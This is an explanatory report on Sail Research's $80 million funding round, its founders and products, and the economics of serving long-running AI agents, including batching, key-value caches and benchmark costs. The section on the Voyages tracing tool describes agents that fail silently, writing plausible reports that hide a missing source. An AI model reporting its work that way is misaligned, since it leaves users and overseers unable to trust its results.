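# Sail Research's $80 million funding round and its infrastructure for long-running AI agents

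## The funding round and the company

Sail Research is a San Francisco company that sells computing for AI agents, programs that work on a task on their own, often for hours. It runs AI models for its customers and rents them the virtual computers their agents work in. Sail Research (2026) announced in a press release on 25 June 2026 that it had raised $80 million in two rounds, at a valuation of $450 million. The company was founded in 2025, and its main service had been on sale for about three months at the time of the announcement.

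### What the company sells

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and sellers of AI charge by the token. Sail sells inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. It uses open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, so any company can run them and sell access. Its press release lists DeepSeek, Gemma, GLM, Kimi and Nemotron, all of which other companies built. A rival with enough chips can offer the same models, so Sail has to compete on things like price, capacity and reliability.

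An agent is a model working in a loop, which Sail Research describes in its developer documentation. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of tools it may use, such as a web search. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The program runs the tool and sends back the result with the entire conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies with text alone. Each call to the model is a turn. A simple question to a chatbot may need only one turn, while a long-running agent (Sail calls it a "long-horizon agent") may go on for hours or days. Lazarus (2026) reported in the Fortune article *A former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future* that one of Sail's early customers, the code-review company Detail.dev, has agents that spend three or four hours looking for bugs in a single codebase.

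Sail has two products for this kind of work. The first is the inference service. Sail tunes it for throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all the requests it is serving, and accepts higher latency, the time one request takes. Customers who can wait longer pay less. As a result of this choice, according to Lazarus, Sail can't power a voice assistant or a live chatbot. The company advertises up to ten times lower cost per token, while Movva, its chief executive, gave Lazarus a range of three to ten times. Both figures are the company's own.

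The second product is the Sailbox, Sail's version of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which an agent can run commands without affecting other systems. Each Sailbox is a virtual machine that keeps its state for as long as the agent needs it, and Sail bills for the resources the agent uses. Sail Research's *Manifesto* presents the two products as parts of one system, although a customer can start with the inference service alone. That service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer who already uses OpenAI's models should not have to rewrite much code.

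### Who invested

A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, usually before it has much of a business. A Series A is the next, generally larger sale, when the startup has a product or at least some evidence of demand. The valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their part of it.

Sequoia led the seed round and Kleiner Perkins led the Series A. Both are long-established Californian venture capital firms. A lead investor normally negotiates the round's terms and puts in the largest share of the money. In *Seed + Series A*, a post on Sail Research's blog, Movva wrote that A* and Abstract Ventures joined Sequoia in the seed round, and that Redpoint Ventures, Theory Ventures, Vine Ventures and CRV joined Kleiner Perkins in the Series A.

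SiliconANGLE's *Sail Research raises $80M to optimize long-horizon AI agents* (2026) swaps the two lead investors, naming Sequoia as the leader of the Series A. Sail's press release and blog post contradict this, as does Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the law firm that advised Sail on the deal. The dates also fit the company's account. Sequoia's portfolio page, *Sail Research*, lists 2025 as the year the firm became a partner, whereas Kleiner Perkins first spoke to Movva only about six months before the June announcement.

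It is less clear whether Sequoia also invested in the Series A. Movva lists it only under the seed round. But Tunguz (2026), in *Full Sail on Asynchronous Inference*, wrote that his firm, Theory Ventures, invested in the Series A alongside Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint and Sequoia. Sequoia may have bought more shares, as early investors often do to keep their stake from shrinking, or Tunguz's wording may be loose.

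The press release names three angel investors, who invest their own money: John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet; Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel; and Tri Dao, chief scientist at Together AI. Movva's post also mentions unnamed angels from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Thinking Machines. Neither the release nor the post lists any of the angels' employers as an investor. Sail has not published how much any of the angels invested.

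Dao stands out among these investors for holding a senior role at Together AI, a likely competitor that also sells inference on open-weight models. Together AI used to employ Movva, and Kleiner Perkins has invested in both companies.

### What the announcement left out

Sail has not disclosed how the $80 million is split between the two rounds, or whether the $450 million valuation is pre-money (before the new investment) or post-money (including it). The stake investors receive is their investment divided by the post-money valuation.

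Suppose, for illustration, that the Series A raised $60 million. If $450 million is the post-money valuation, the Series A investors bought 60/450 of the company, or 13.3%. If it is the pre-money valuation, they bought 60/510, or 11.8%. With a $50 million Series A, the stakes would be 11.1% and 10%, respectively. Nobody outside the deal can tell which figure is closest.

If the $450 million valuation is the one set in the Series A, as is usual when companies report such figures, the Series A investors bought at most 80/450 of the company, a little under 18%, even if the full $80 million came from that round. The published figures don't set a similar limit for the seed investors, who paid a separate price that Sail has not published. A dollar of seed money normally buys a larger share than a dollar invested later, so the outside investors' combined holding could be well above 18%.

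SiliconANGLE reported that the Series A supplied most of the money, but gave no figure. That is plausible, since Series A rounds tend to be larger than seed rounds, but the claim appears in the same passage as the mistake about the leads. WSGR's headline calls the whole $80 million a Series A, but the text below it describes a seed and a Series A, so the headline looks like shorthand.

Sail has not disclosed its revenue either, only its volume. The service was already processing trillions of tokens a week by June, according to Lazarus. Revenue can't be estimated from that figure without knowing which models customers used and what they paid, because the price of a token depends on the model and on how long the customer agrees to wait. The press release names three customers, Jack and Jill, Detail.dev, and Parallel Web Systems, which supplies web data to agents. Movva's post adds a fourth,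 Quadrillion. A handful of heavy users may account for most of the traffic, but Sail has released no breakdown.

Without revenue figures for Sail, it is hard to judge whether its $450 million valuation was high. The Next Web's *Sail raises $80M to make AI agents cheaper to run* (2026) compares it with two other deals of the period. Baseten, another inference company, had recently raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of up to $13 billion, and the cloud company Nebius had paid $643 million for Eigen AI, a startup of 20 people. The article concludes that Sail's valuation looks modest and leaves plenty of room to grow. That conclusion seems premature, because whether Sail was cheap depends on how its sales and growth compare with Baseten's. The two deals are good evidence that buyers were paying heavily for inference expertise in 2026, and the Eigen AI price suggests that a small team with the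 right skills could command hundreds of millions of dollars.

Movva wrote only that Sail would use the money to build the most efficient infrastructure for long-horizon agents. He didn't give a budget or say how much would go to hiring, computers and research.

### The founders

Neil Movva is the chief executive and Samir Menon is the chief technology officer. They met on their first day at Stanford University, where they took the same classes. Both graduated in 2019 with bachelor's and master's degrees, Movva in electrical engineering and Menon in computer science.

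Movva, who was 28 at the time of the announcement, has spent most of his career making neural networks run fast on particular chips. At Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, he worked on the first generation of Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of a neural network's arithmetic, according to the biography in AI Council's *Neil Movva*. Sail's press release says he spent years at Nvidia. Lazarus reports that he watched the company turn from gaming chips to AI in 2016 and 2017, which would mean he was a student for at least part of that time. He then went to Apple to work on the Neural Engine, the part of the iPhone's processor that runs neural networks, and grew frustrated that Apple's ambitions for it went no further than animated emoji.

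In most accounts, his next job was at Together AI. Kleiner Perkins' *Sail* (2026) describes him as the company's first kernels hire. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Well-written kernels can get many more tokens out of the same hardware. Movva went on to lead a team of kernel programmers at Together. He told Lazarus that the company had made its engineering trade-offs for interactive applications, and that this convinced him long-running agents needed their own system.

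These accounts omit Blyss, a company Movva and Menon founded between Apple and Together AI. Y Combinator's *Blyss* gives its founding year as 2022. Blyss went through Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that gives young companies a little money and some coaching, in the winter of 2023. Its first product was a database that let customers fetch a record without revealing to the server which record it was. It used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. Blyss later turned to running AI models inside secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a processor that keep data encrypted even while the model is working on it. Y Combinator now lists the company as inactive, with a team of two.

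Neither the press release nor the Fortune article mentions Blyss, although it is the most relevant thing the two founders had done together. At Blyss they had already tried to sell AI inference, using privacy to attract customers where Sail now uses price. This earlier work also explains why Lazarus writes that the founders "reunited" in late 2025.

Menon's background is in security. Before Blyss, he did research on homomorphic encryption with the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh and worked at Yubico, which makes physical login keys. He has also worked in security engineering at Apple, probably after Blyss, because the founders mentioned Apple only for Movva when they introduced themselves on Y Combinator's site. Both founders are former Apple engineers, though the Fortune headline mentions only one.

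### From founding to December 2026

The company's short history runs as follows.

- 2025: Movva and Menon found Sail, and Sequoia invests. Lazarus puts the start of their work together late in the year.
- Around December 2025: Movva has his first conversation with Aditya Naganath, the Kleiner Perkins partner who went on to back the company. There was no product on the market yet.
- March 2026: Sail launches its inference service.
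- 22 April 2026: Sail Research publishes a blog post on using its service for deep research, in which an agent works through many sources to answer a question.
- 27 April 2026: Sail Research's *Introducing Sailboxes* (2026) announces the second product, in a private beta that customers have to ask to join.
- 17 June 2026: Sail introduces Voyages, a tool that automatically records what a customer's agents do.
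- 25 June 2026: Sail announces the $80 million. The copy of the news on its own blog bears the previous day's date.
- 14 July 2026: Sailboxes become available to everyone, as Sail Research's *Sailboxes are now general access* (2026) records.

The customers and token volumes in the funding announcement therefore reflect at most a few months of business. Nearly all of that business was inference, because Sailboxes were still in private beta when the round was announced.

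News searches up to early December 2026 found no further funding round and no sale of the company, so $80 million is the latest known total. This is fairly weak evidence that nothing has happened, because private companies do not have to announce investments promptly. If Sequoia's date is right, Sail did not announce its seed funding for roughly half a year or longer.

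## Long-running agents and their demand for tokens

A long-running agent is an AI system that works through many turns, over hours or days, with nobody waiting on each one. Sail Research (2026) used much the same description in its press release. Kleiner Perkins includes agents that run for only minutes, which takes in a much larger market. For Sail, whether anyone is waiting matters more than running time. Slow, cheap inference suits a ten-minute job that runs overnight but is a poor fit for an hour-long job that its user watches.

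With a chatbot, someone is: the person who asked reads the answer as it appears.

A coding assistant may take as many turns as a long-running agent, but slow turns are a nuisance if a developer is watching. Cognition, which makes coding agents, wrote that its bug-finding model had to work in near-real time to keep users in flow. It wanted to avoid what it calls "The Semi-Async Valley of Death", where a wait is long enough to break a developer's concentration but too short to start something else.

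A batch job, such as sorting a million support emails by topic, runs unattended, and its requests are independent, so the provider can run them in any order, whenever a machine is free. An agent, by contrast, can't send its second request until it has the result of the first. Doubleword, which sells inference at several speeds, has a sample code-review agent that takes about 25 turns. The company warns that batch processing could stretch a single review into days. If each turn spent two hours in a queue, the review would spend about 50 hours waiting.

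### One run, turn by turn

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the developer's program has to resend the whole history at every turn. Splunk's *What is Agent Tokenomics?* gives the example of a user asking whether a customer's last three orders qualify for a refund. The question is about 20 tokens long, but the program adds 1,500 tokens of instructions, 3,000 of tool descriptions and 2,500 of customer data, which brings the first call to about 7,000. The model replies with roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a request to use a tool, so the second call is 10,000 tokens long. The third is 13,000 and the fourth 17,000. Over the four calls, the model processes 47,000 input tokens, though the conversation is only 17,000 long.

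If the first call has P tokens and each turn adds d more, the model reads nP + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens over n turns. With 7,000 tokens at the start and a steady 3,000 added each time, the totals are:

| Turns | Length of the last call | Total tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 46,000 |
| 25 | 79,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50 | 154,000 | 4.0 million |
| 100 | 304,000 | 15.6 million |

Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the amount of text the model reads. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a model accepts only so much text at once. Many agents replace older history with a summary when they approach the limit, and from then on the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

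*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each, carrying the full history forward at every turn. The paper also traced a 31-turn run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a fault in Astropy, an astronomy software library. In the first turn the model planned its approach, and most of the cost was output. At turn 10 it opened a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault, so newly added text cost the most. It wrote another test script at turn 17, ran tests and read the results at turn 23, and summarized the fix at turn 31. Other costs spiked at these turns, while the cost of rereading the history rose steadily throughout the run.

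Providers can save their work on text the model has already processed and charge less when that text is sent again, as cached input. Even at the discount, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of Sonnet 4.5's work across the 500 problems, so a company that serves agents is mostly selling the reprocessing of old text. Each output token cost many times as much, but the model produced few of them. *Observations on AI agent token consumption*, a commentary by a company that monitors its customers' AI traffic, gives the study's ratio as about 153 input tokens for each output token, against 1.33 in chat.

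### What Sail's customers run

Detail.dev's code reviews are the clearest example of a job that can wait. Its three- to four-hour searches are meant to catch bugs that Lazarus says a five-minute review would miss. A bug that has been in the code for months can usually wait overnight to be found. OpenAI tells users of its security scanner that a first scan can also take several hours, or multiple days for a larger repository.

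Suppose one of these agents takes 30 seconds per turn, including the time its tools need, and its history averages 100,000 tokens. In four hours it completes 480 turns and reads 48 million tokens. Sail's press release mentions agents that use billions of tokens on a single task. At the same average length, one billion tokens would take 10,000 turns, and a single agent would have to complete each turn in under 1.5 seconds to finish in four hours. A job of that size needs many agents working at once, which fits the remark by Menon, Sail's technology chief, about thousands of concurrent calls.

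Sail Research also claims that agents produce better work the more computation and context they get. Bai and colleagues found only limited support for this. When a model attempted the same problem several times, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This is evidence against letting one agent work without direction, but it doesn't rule out Detail's approach, since searching more of a codebase is different from spending longer on one known fault. The models in the study are also well behind those on sale now.

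Less is publicly known about the other customers. According to Sail Research's *Overview*, Jack & Jill matches job seekers' résumés with job descriptions from thousands of employers. One candidate's match probably doesn't depend on another's, so this work may be much like a batch job. In the press release, Parallel's co-founder, Travers Nisbet, mentioned a shared belief in background agents but didn't describe a particular workload.

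Quadrillion appears to be Quadrillion Labs. Its product, Qualia, runs experiments and analyses data for researchers, according to Built In NYC. The jobs site Simplify lists quantitative hedge funds and AI labs as Qualia's intended customers, and persistent agent sessions as one of its features.

### Where the demand figures come from

Three statistics in Lazarus's article carry much of the case for Sail's market. One is that agents use tokens at 50 to 500 times the rate of simple chat. Lazarus gives no source for it, and published estimates vary enormously:

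- Gartner (2026) puts an agent at 5 to 30 times the tokens of a standard chatbot per task.
- Anthropic's figures, as Sista AI relays them, are about 4 times for a single agent and 15 times for several working together.
- Bai and colleagues measured about 1,200 times, comparing their coding tasks with conversations about code.

These estimates can all be right because a refund check and a software repair are very different jobs. A multiplier of 50 to 500 is believable for substantial agent work, but it varies too much by task to apply to a chat bill, particularly when most of the extra tokens are cached and cheap.

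The claim that company AI bills tripled while token prices fell probably comes from The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled*, published on 5 June, three weeks before the Fortune article. It cites unnamed industry analyses for an estimated increase of 320%, which, taken literally, is more than a quadrupling. It also reports that the average company's AI budget grew nearly sixfold, from $1.2 million in 2024 to $7 million in 2026. The 98% is the fall in the price of performance equal to that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Companies that moved to newer, more expensive models did not see their prices fall nearly that much.

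Other sources better support a tripling. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that enterprise spending on language models tripled in the 12 months to the end of 2025. If that is a total for the whole market, it includes companies that had only just started buying, so a typical company's bill may have grown less. McKinsey also blames several things besides agents, such as using expensive models for simple tasks. In June, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. That is 5.5 times the tokens at half the price, or 2.75 times the spending.

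In September, Fortune (2026) published data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, on what American businesses paid for tokens. The average price had fallen 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens.

The third statistic, a 24-fold increase in token use by 2030, is a forecast. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), the analyst Jim Schneider explains that his team simulated common uses of agents, such as booking travel and answering help-line calls, and counted the tokens. Token use would have to more than double every year from 2026 to reach the forecast of 120 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030.

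The 24-fold forecast is for the whole market, including consumers and work that Sail cannot serve. Schneider's team found a real-time voice agent that cost more than the human it would replace, partly because of its latency requirements. The share of the forecast demand that can wait is unknown.

### What agents used in 2026

The best measurements from 2026 come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to PPC Land, agents were using nearly five times as many tokens as human users by August, and agents' token use had grown about fourteenfold since February. Mboizi (2026), in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, attributes the analysis to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

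More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, so the agents' share of spending must be well below their share of tokens. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price, input that is 85% cached costs, on average, less than a quarter of the normal price per token.

OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. SaaStr estimated that it handled roughly 1% of global inference when its volume was 28 trillion tokens a week. Its customers are mostly developers, and its figures leave out most chatbot use, which happens in AI companies' own apps. Some of the fourteenfold growth may be usage that moved to OpenRouter from other services. The figures also don't separate unattended agents from coding assistants supervised by a developer, the distinction that matters most to Sail.

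SaaStr's figures suggest a higher starting point than Goldman's. If 28 trillion tokens a week was 1% of the world's use, the total was about 12 quadrillion a month, while Goldman's forecast implies about 5 quadrillion in 2026. Both numbers are rough and may not count the same things, but from a base of 12 quadrillion, Goldman's 2030 total would be a tenfold increase.

### Agents that cannot wait

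Kleiner Perkins argues that when agents use this many tokens, cost and scale replace latency as the bottleneck. General Compute's *The Agentic Inference Tax* argues nearly the opposite, that because an agent makes its calls one after another, delays that are tolerable in chat add up over a run. Kleiner has invested in slow inference and General Compute sells fast inference, so each has a financial interest in its position.

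How long an agent can wait at each turn depends on the deadline for the whole job and the number of turns that have to happen in sequence. An agent with 500 such turns and 12 hours overnight to finish them has about 86 seconds for each, including the time its tools take. That is far more slack than a chatbot has, but if every turn took ten minutes, the job would last almost three and a half days.

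An agent has less time to finish when a software release is waiting on it. Cloudflare uses agents to review its engineers' proposed code changes and block those with serious problems. Doubleword reckons that people want this kind of review in under ten minutes, which leaves 24 seconds per turn for a review with 25 turns. At two minutes per turn, the review would take 50 minutes, and the engineer might have to repeat it after fixing a problem. Some of Detail's work is also of this kind, since Detail's agents analyse pull requests (proposed changes) as well as whole codebases, according to Sail's press release.

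Security alerts are harder to sort by urgency. Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* describes how an agent on a triage queue plans, calls a tool, tries again if the result is thin and escalates when its confidence drops. If the queue holds security alerts, most may be false alarms, but one may come from an intruder who is copying files while the agent works. A company can't tell which alerts are urgent until the agent has investigated them, so it can't simply send the others to a slow service. It could run a quick first check on fast inference and leave the remaining work for later, but it would then need two services.

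Agents can also hand parts of a job to subagents. Cloudflare's system launches up to seven specialist reviewers, and a coordinator combines their findings into one comment. The coordinator can't finish until the slowest reviewer has reported. If each of the seven has a 5% chance of a long delay, independently of the others, the chance that at least one holds up the review is about 30%. For work like this, the provider has to keep very long waits rare as well as keeping the average wait low.

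How much delay an agent can tolerate therefore depends on the job. Sail's natural market is work with a distant deadline, though even then a customer may need faster service for some steps.

### Silent failures and Voyages

Leaving an agent unattended makes its mistakes harder to notice. Sail Research's *Introducing Voyages* begins its case for the tracing tool the company launched on 17 June 2026 with the claim that "long-horizon agents fail silently." An ordinary program often stops and prints a message when it hits an error, but an agent that fails to open a web page may try another and go on to write a plausible report without its most important source. The finished report may show no sign of the failure.

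Voyages recorded what agents did, with one "Voyage" for each task. Developers could name the agents in a Voyage and the steps each performed, which Sail calls spans. The software automatically linked every call to Sail's inference service and every command run in a Sailbox to the right agent and step. It also recorded errors and the files an agent produced. Developers could label successive versions of an agent and compare their success rates and running times, which would help them notice if a new prompt had made the agent perform worse. Voyages was free with every Sail account while it was in beta.

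The record was more useful for investigating failures than for detecting them. According to Sail Research's documentation, the standard setup marked a run as completed if the program exited cleanly and as failed if it stopped on an error. A research agent that finished normally with a wrong answer would count as completed unless the developer had added a check. Otherwise, someone had to suspect the mistake and read the trace to find it.

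Sail has since added a notice to its documentation, without giving a reason, that it is retiring the Voyages dashboard from general use, though existing connections through its programming interface still work. The dashboard let people follow a run step by step, so retiring it removes the part of Voyages that most directly addressed silent failure. Customers without their own viewer will need another company's tracing tool.

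## Why slower tokens can cost less to produce

Sail's case for low prices rests partly on how GPUs generate text. A GPU can usually produce more tokens per hour if each customer receives them more slowly, because the requests then share some of the work. The savings depend on how long the requests are, and agents' requests are very long.

### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the input at once. For each token, it computes numbers it will need when processing later tokens and stores them in the key-value cache. During decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones.

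Prefill is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can calculate, and decode by how fast it can read from memory. In both phases, the GPU has to move the model's weights (its trained parameters) from memory to its processing cores. In prefill, moving them once serves thousands of input tokens. In decode, the GPU has to read them again for every step, and with only one request it does very little calculation each time. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Decoding a single request takes about one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's computing power is idle.

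Batching uses some of that power. The GPU reads the weights once and computes the next token for every request in a group, or batch. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the best batch size for short requests, at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. A smaller batch wastes computing power, while a larger one slows every customer's tokens without making them cheaper. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the best size is about 295 requests.

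Up to that point, batching barely slows short requests. The slowdown comes from the key-value cache. Each request needs its own cache because its text is different, and the GPU has to read all of the caches at every step. *HiKV* (2026) reports that, for a small Llama 3 model with long inputs, the cache accounts for around 20% of memory traffic with one request and over 90% with a batch of 64.

The cache grows with the length of the text. In Llama 3 70B, according to Singh, each token takes about 328 kilobytes, so a history of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed version of about 69 kilobytes per token.

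### The cost of a token

A rough formula for the time taken by one decode step is the larger of:

- (weight bytes + batch size × cache bytes per request) ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic operations ÷ computing speed

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the GPU can read per second. Each step produces one token for every request in the batch, so the machine's output per second is the batch size divided by the step time. The cost per token is the machine's hourly price divided by the tokens it produces in an hour.

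A hypothetical GPU costs $3 an hour and has 141 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The model's weights take up 70 GB, which leaves 71 GB for caches.

| Requests in the batch | Cache per request | Step time | Tokens per second for each request | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GB | 14.8 ms | 68 | $12.33 |
| 50 | 1 GB | 25.0 ms | 40 | $0.42 |
| 71 | 1 GB | 29.4 ms | 34 | $0.34 |
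| 1 | 10 GB | 16.7 ms | 60 | $13.89 |
| 7 | 10 GB | 29.2 ms | 34 | $3.47 |

If each request has a 1 GB cache, serving fifty requests at once instead of one slows each customer's output by about 40% and cuts the cost per token by a factor of 30. With 10 GB caches, only seven requests fit in memory, and the cost falls by at most a factor of four.

Arithmetic doesn't limit speed in any of these cases. At one byte per weight, the model has 70 billion weights and needs about 140 billion operations per token. A GPU that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would finish the arithmetic for one token in each of fifty requests in 7 ms, well before it finished reading from memory.

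The 10 GB case is the realistic one for agents. vLLM (2026), published by the developers of a widely used open-source program for running models, describes recorded coding-agent sessions in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. At DeepSeek-V2's 69 kilobytes per token, a history of that length takes 9.8 GB. At Llama 3 70B's rate it takes about 47 GB, so the hypothetical GPU could serve only one such request at a time.

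The table also shows that a very patient customer gains little more. Going from 50 requests to 71 saves only another 17%. A GPU can't read more than its memory holds, so a step here never takes longer than about 29 ms, and every customer gets at least 34 tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, puts the time to read all 80 GB of an H100's memory at 24 ms, or 42 tokens per second. People read perhaps 10 tokens per second, so a chat service can run large batches too and get most of the saving in the table.

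### Where the formula is too simple

Real GPUs fall well short of their advertised bandwidth, particularly with one request. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models decoding a single request and found that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached about 81%. Starting and synchronizing the many small programs in each step takes time, and this overhead is a larger share of the total on a fast chip. One request would probably cost more than $12 per million tokens on a real machine, so the formula may understate the benefit of adding the first few requests to a batch.

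Many of the models that Sail runs also use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 256 "experts" in each of its main layers and sends each token to eight of them. Different requests need different experts, so a larger batch has to read more of them. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a batch of around 32 used 50–60% of the experts in a layer. These models therefore need larger batches before requests share most of the weights they read.

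Larger batches need more memory, which a provider can get by spreading one copy of the model over several GPUs. If eight of the hypothetical GPUs shared the 70 GB of weights, they would have room for 105 requests with 10 GB caches, compared with 56 if each GPU held its own copy. The cost would fall from $3.47 to about $1.85 per million tokens, ignoring the time the GPUs spend exchanging data. This favours companies with enough traffic to fill a large group of machines.

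Model developers are also shrinking the cache. Most layers of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, keep a record that stays the same size however long the text becomes. But a server has to save copies of that record at several points to reuse the text later, which reduces the saving. vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

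### Measured speeds and costs

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, runs InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), a public benchmark that tests open-weight models on hundreds of GPUs at many batch sizes. For DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 chips, Patel and colleagues put the cost at about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user gets 50 tokens per second, and about $4 at 125 tokens per second. That is seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic similarly charged 6 to 12 times the normal price for the "fast mode" of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 2.5 times as fast.

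The difference is larger at the extremes. In a configuration that SemiAnalysis published in August 2026, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU, so each token cost about thirty times as much to produce.

These results confirm the trade-off, but slow service is seven or thirty times cheaper only when compared with unusually fast service. Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of DeepSeek R1 on OpenRouter delivered about 35 tokens per second, which is already near the cheap end of the range, so the results don't show that most customers would save that much by switching to slower service.

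Fast service is also getting cheaper. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, using computing power that would otherwise be idle. Multi-token prediction, a version built into some models, cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second on Nvidia's GB300 system from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, according to Patel and colleagues. Speculative decoding helps less with large batches, which leave less computing power idle, so it probably narrows the cost gap between fast and slow service.

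Larger batches eventually stop reducing the cost per token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Throughput stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000 tokens of input per request, and at about 130 with 25,000 tokens, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Beyond those points, a larger batch slows every request without saving money. However, Epoch AI assumes that the model must prefill all of the input for each request. An agent that reuses most of its history needs much less arithmetic, so its limit should be higher. The calculation is also optimistic about hardware performance. Before Epoch AI adjusted it to match InferenceX data, it overestimated measured performance by a factor of five on average.

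### Measurements with agents

The older InferenceX tests used random text and didn't allow cache reuse, so they are a poor guide to agents. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an example on its methodology page of a turn late in a session, the model takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, prefills 1,600 new ones and writes 390.

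Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) show in *AgentX* how much memory size matters for this work. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers with two kinds of Nvidia chip, the B200 and the B300, which has 50% more memory. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and the B200 server for 22 million. The extra memory nearly doubled the cache space because the model's weights take up the same amount on both. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server already had 91% of the input in GPU memory. With 196 sessions, the B200 server had 73% in GPU memory and fetched nearly 20% from the server's ordinary memory.

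The best results for serving agent workloads don't require slow service. On twelve GB300 chips, vLLM ran 256 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once and delivered about 58 tokens per second to each user at the 90th percentile. Together the chips cost $27.72 an hour, and each processed 83,000 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost less than one cent. That figure covers only the hardware, and it isn't comparable with the output costs above because nearly all of the tokens were cached input. The result is still a demanding benchmark for Sail, which asks its customers to accept slower responses.

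Patience may help more with prefill, the processing of input before a response starts, than with the speed of the response. A long prefill can hold up decoding for every other request on the machine. Most services prevent this by cutting prefill into chunks and decoding a little between them, which adds overhead. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured that overhead by running Qwen-2.5-32B on eight Nvidia H20 chips with simulated agents. Compared with no chunking, the smallest chunks reduced throughput by 15% with 8,000-token histories, 40% with 32,000 and 60% with 64,000. On this measure, patience helps more as histories get longer, even though batching helps less.

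The smallest chunks are an extreme setting. With the chunk size that Lian and colleagues consider typical of real services, throughput at 64,000 tokens fell from 5,130 to 4,260 tokens per second, or 17%. (The paper gives 20.4%, which is the drop divided by the lower number, unlike its other percentages.) They also removed all the pauses between an agent's turns to maximize the load, so a normal workload would probably lose less.

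AgentX includes a case with a larger gain. SGLang, another open-source program for running models, kept starting new prefills while requests already decoding sat idle. When its developers forced it to decode between prefills, output throughput rose by 141%, according to Quilici and colleagues. The median wait for the first token also rose, from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Few chat users would accept either wait, but both could be acceptable for an agent working overnight.

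### Keeping the cache while an agent waits

An agent stops using the GPU whenever it calls a tool, but it will need its cache again when the result comes back. The provider can leave the cache in GPU memory, where it takes up space that active requests could use. It can also move the cache to ordinary memory or a solid-state drive and reload it later, or delete it and repeat the prefill.

If the cache is deleted, the prefill has to be repeated. On the hypothetical GPU, doing this for 142,000 tokens would take at least 20 seconds of the whole machine's time and cost about 1.7 cents. That is about eleven times the cost of the output that needed the cache, since writing 444 tokens in a batch of seven costs about 0.15 cents. Losing one cache could therefore cancel the saving from batching.

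*Continuum* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed keeping each cache in GPU memory for a limited time. Most tool calls are short, and the average was under a second in the paper's recordings of agents fixing software. A few calls take far longer, and the slowest 10% of web page fetches accounted for over half of total fetching time. When an agent calls a tool, Continuum estimates how long the call will take and weighs the benefit of keeping the cache against the memory it occupies. If the tool hasn't finished when the time limit expires, the cache can be removed.

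Keeping an agent's cache in GPU memory also saves the agent from having to queue again. An agent that has lost its space in memory must wait for other requests to finish, even if reloading its cache takes no time, and this may happen at every turn. In the main experiments, Continuum reduced delays by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.10 to 3.22. *SAGA* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It keeps the cache long enough for 95% of calls to that kind of tool to finish, or for less time when memory is more than 70% full.

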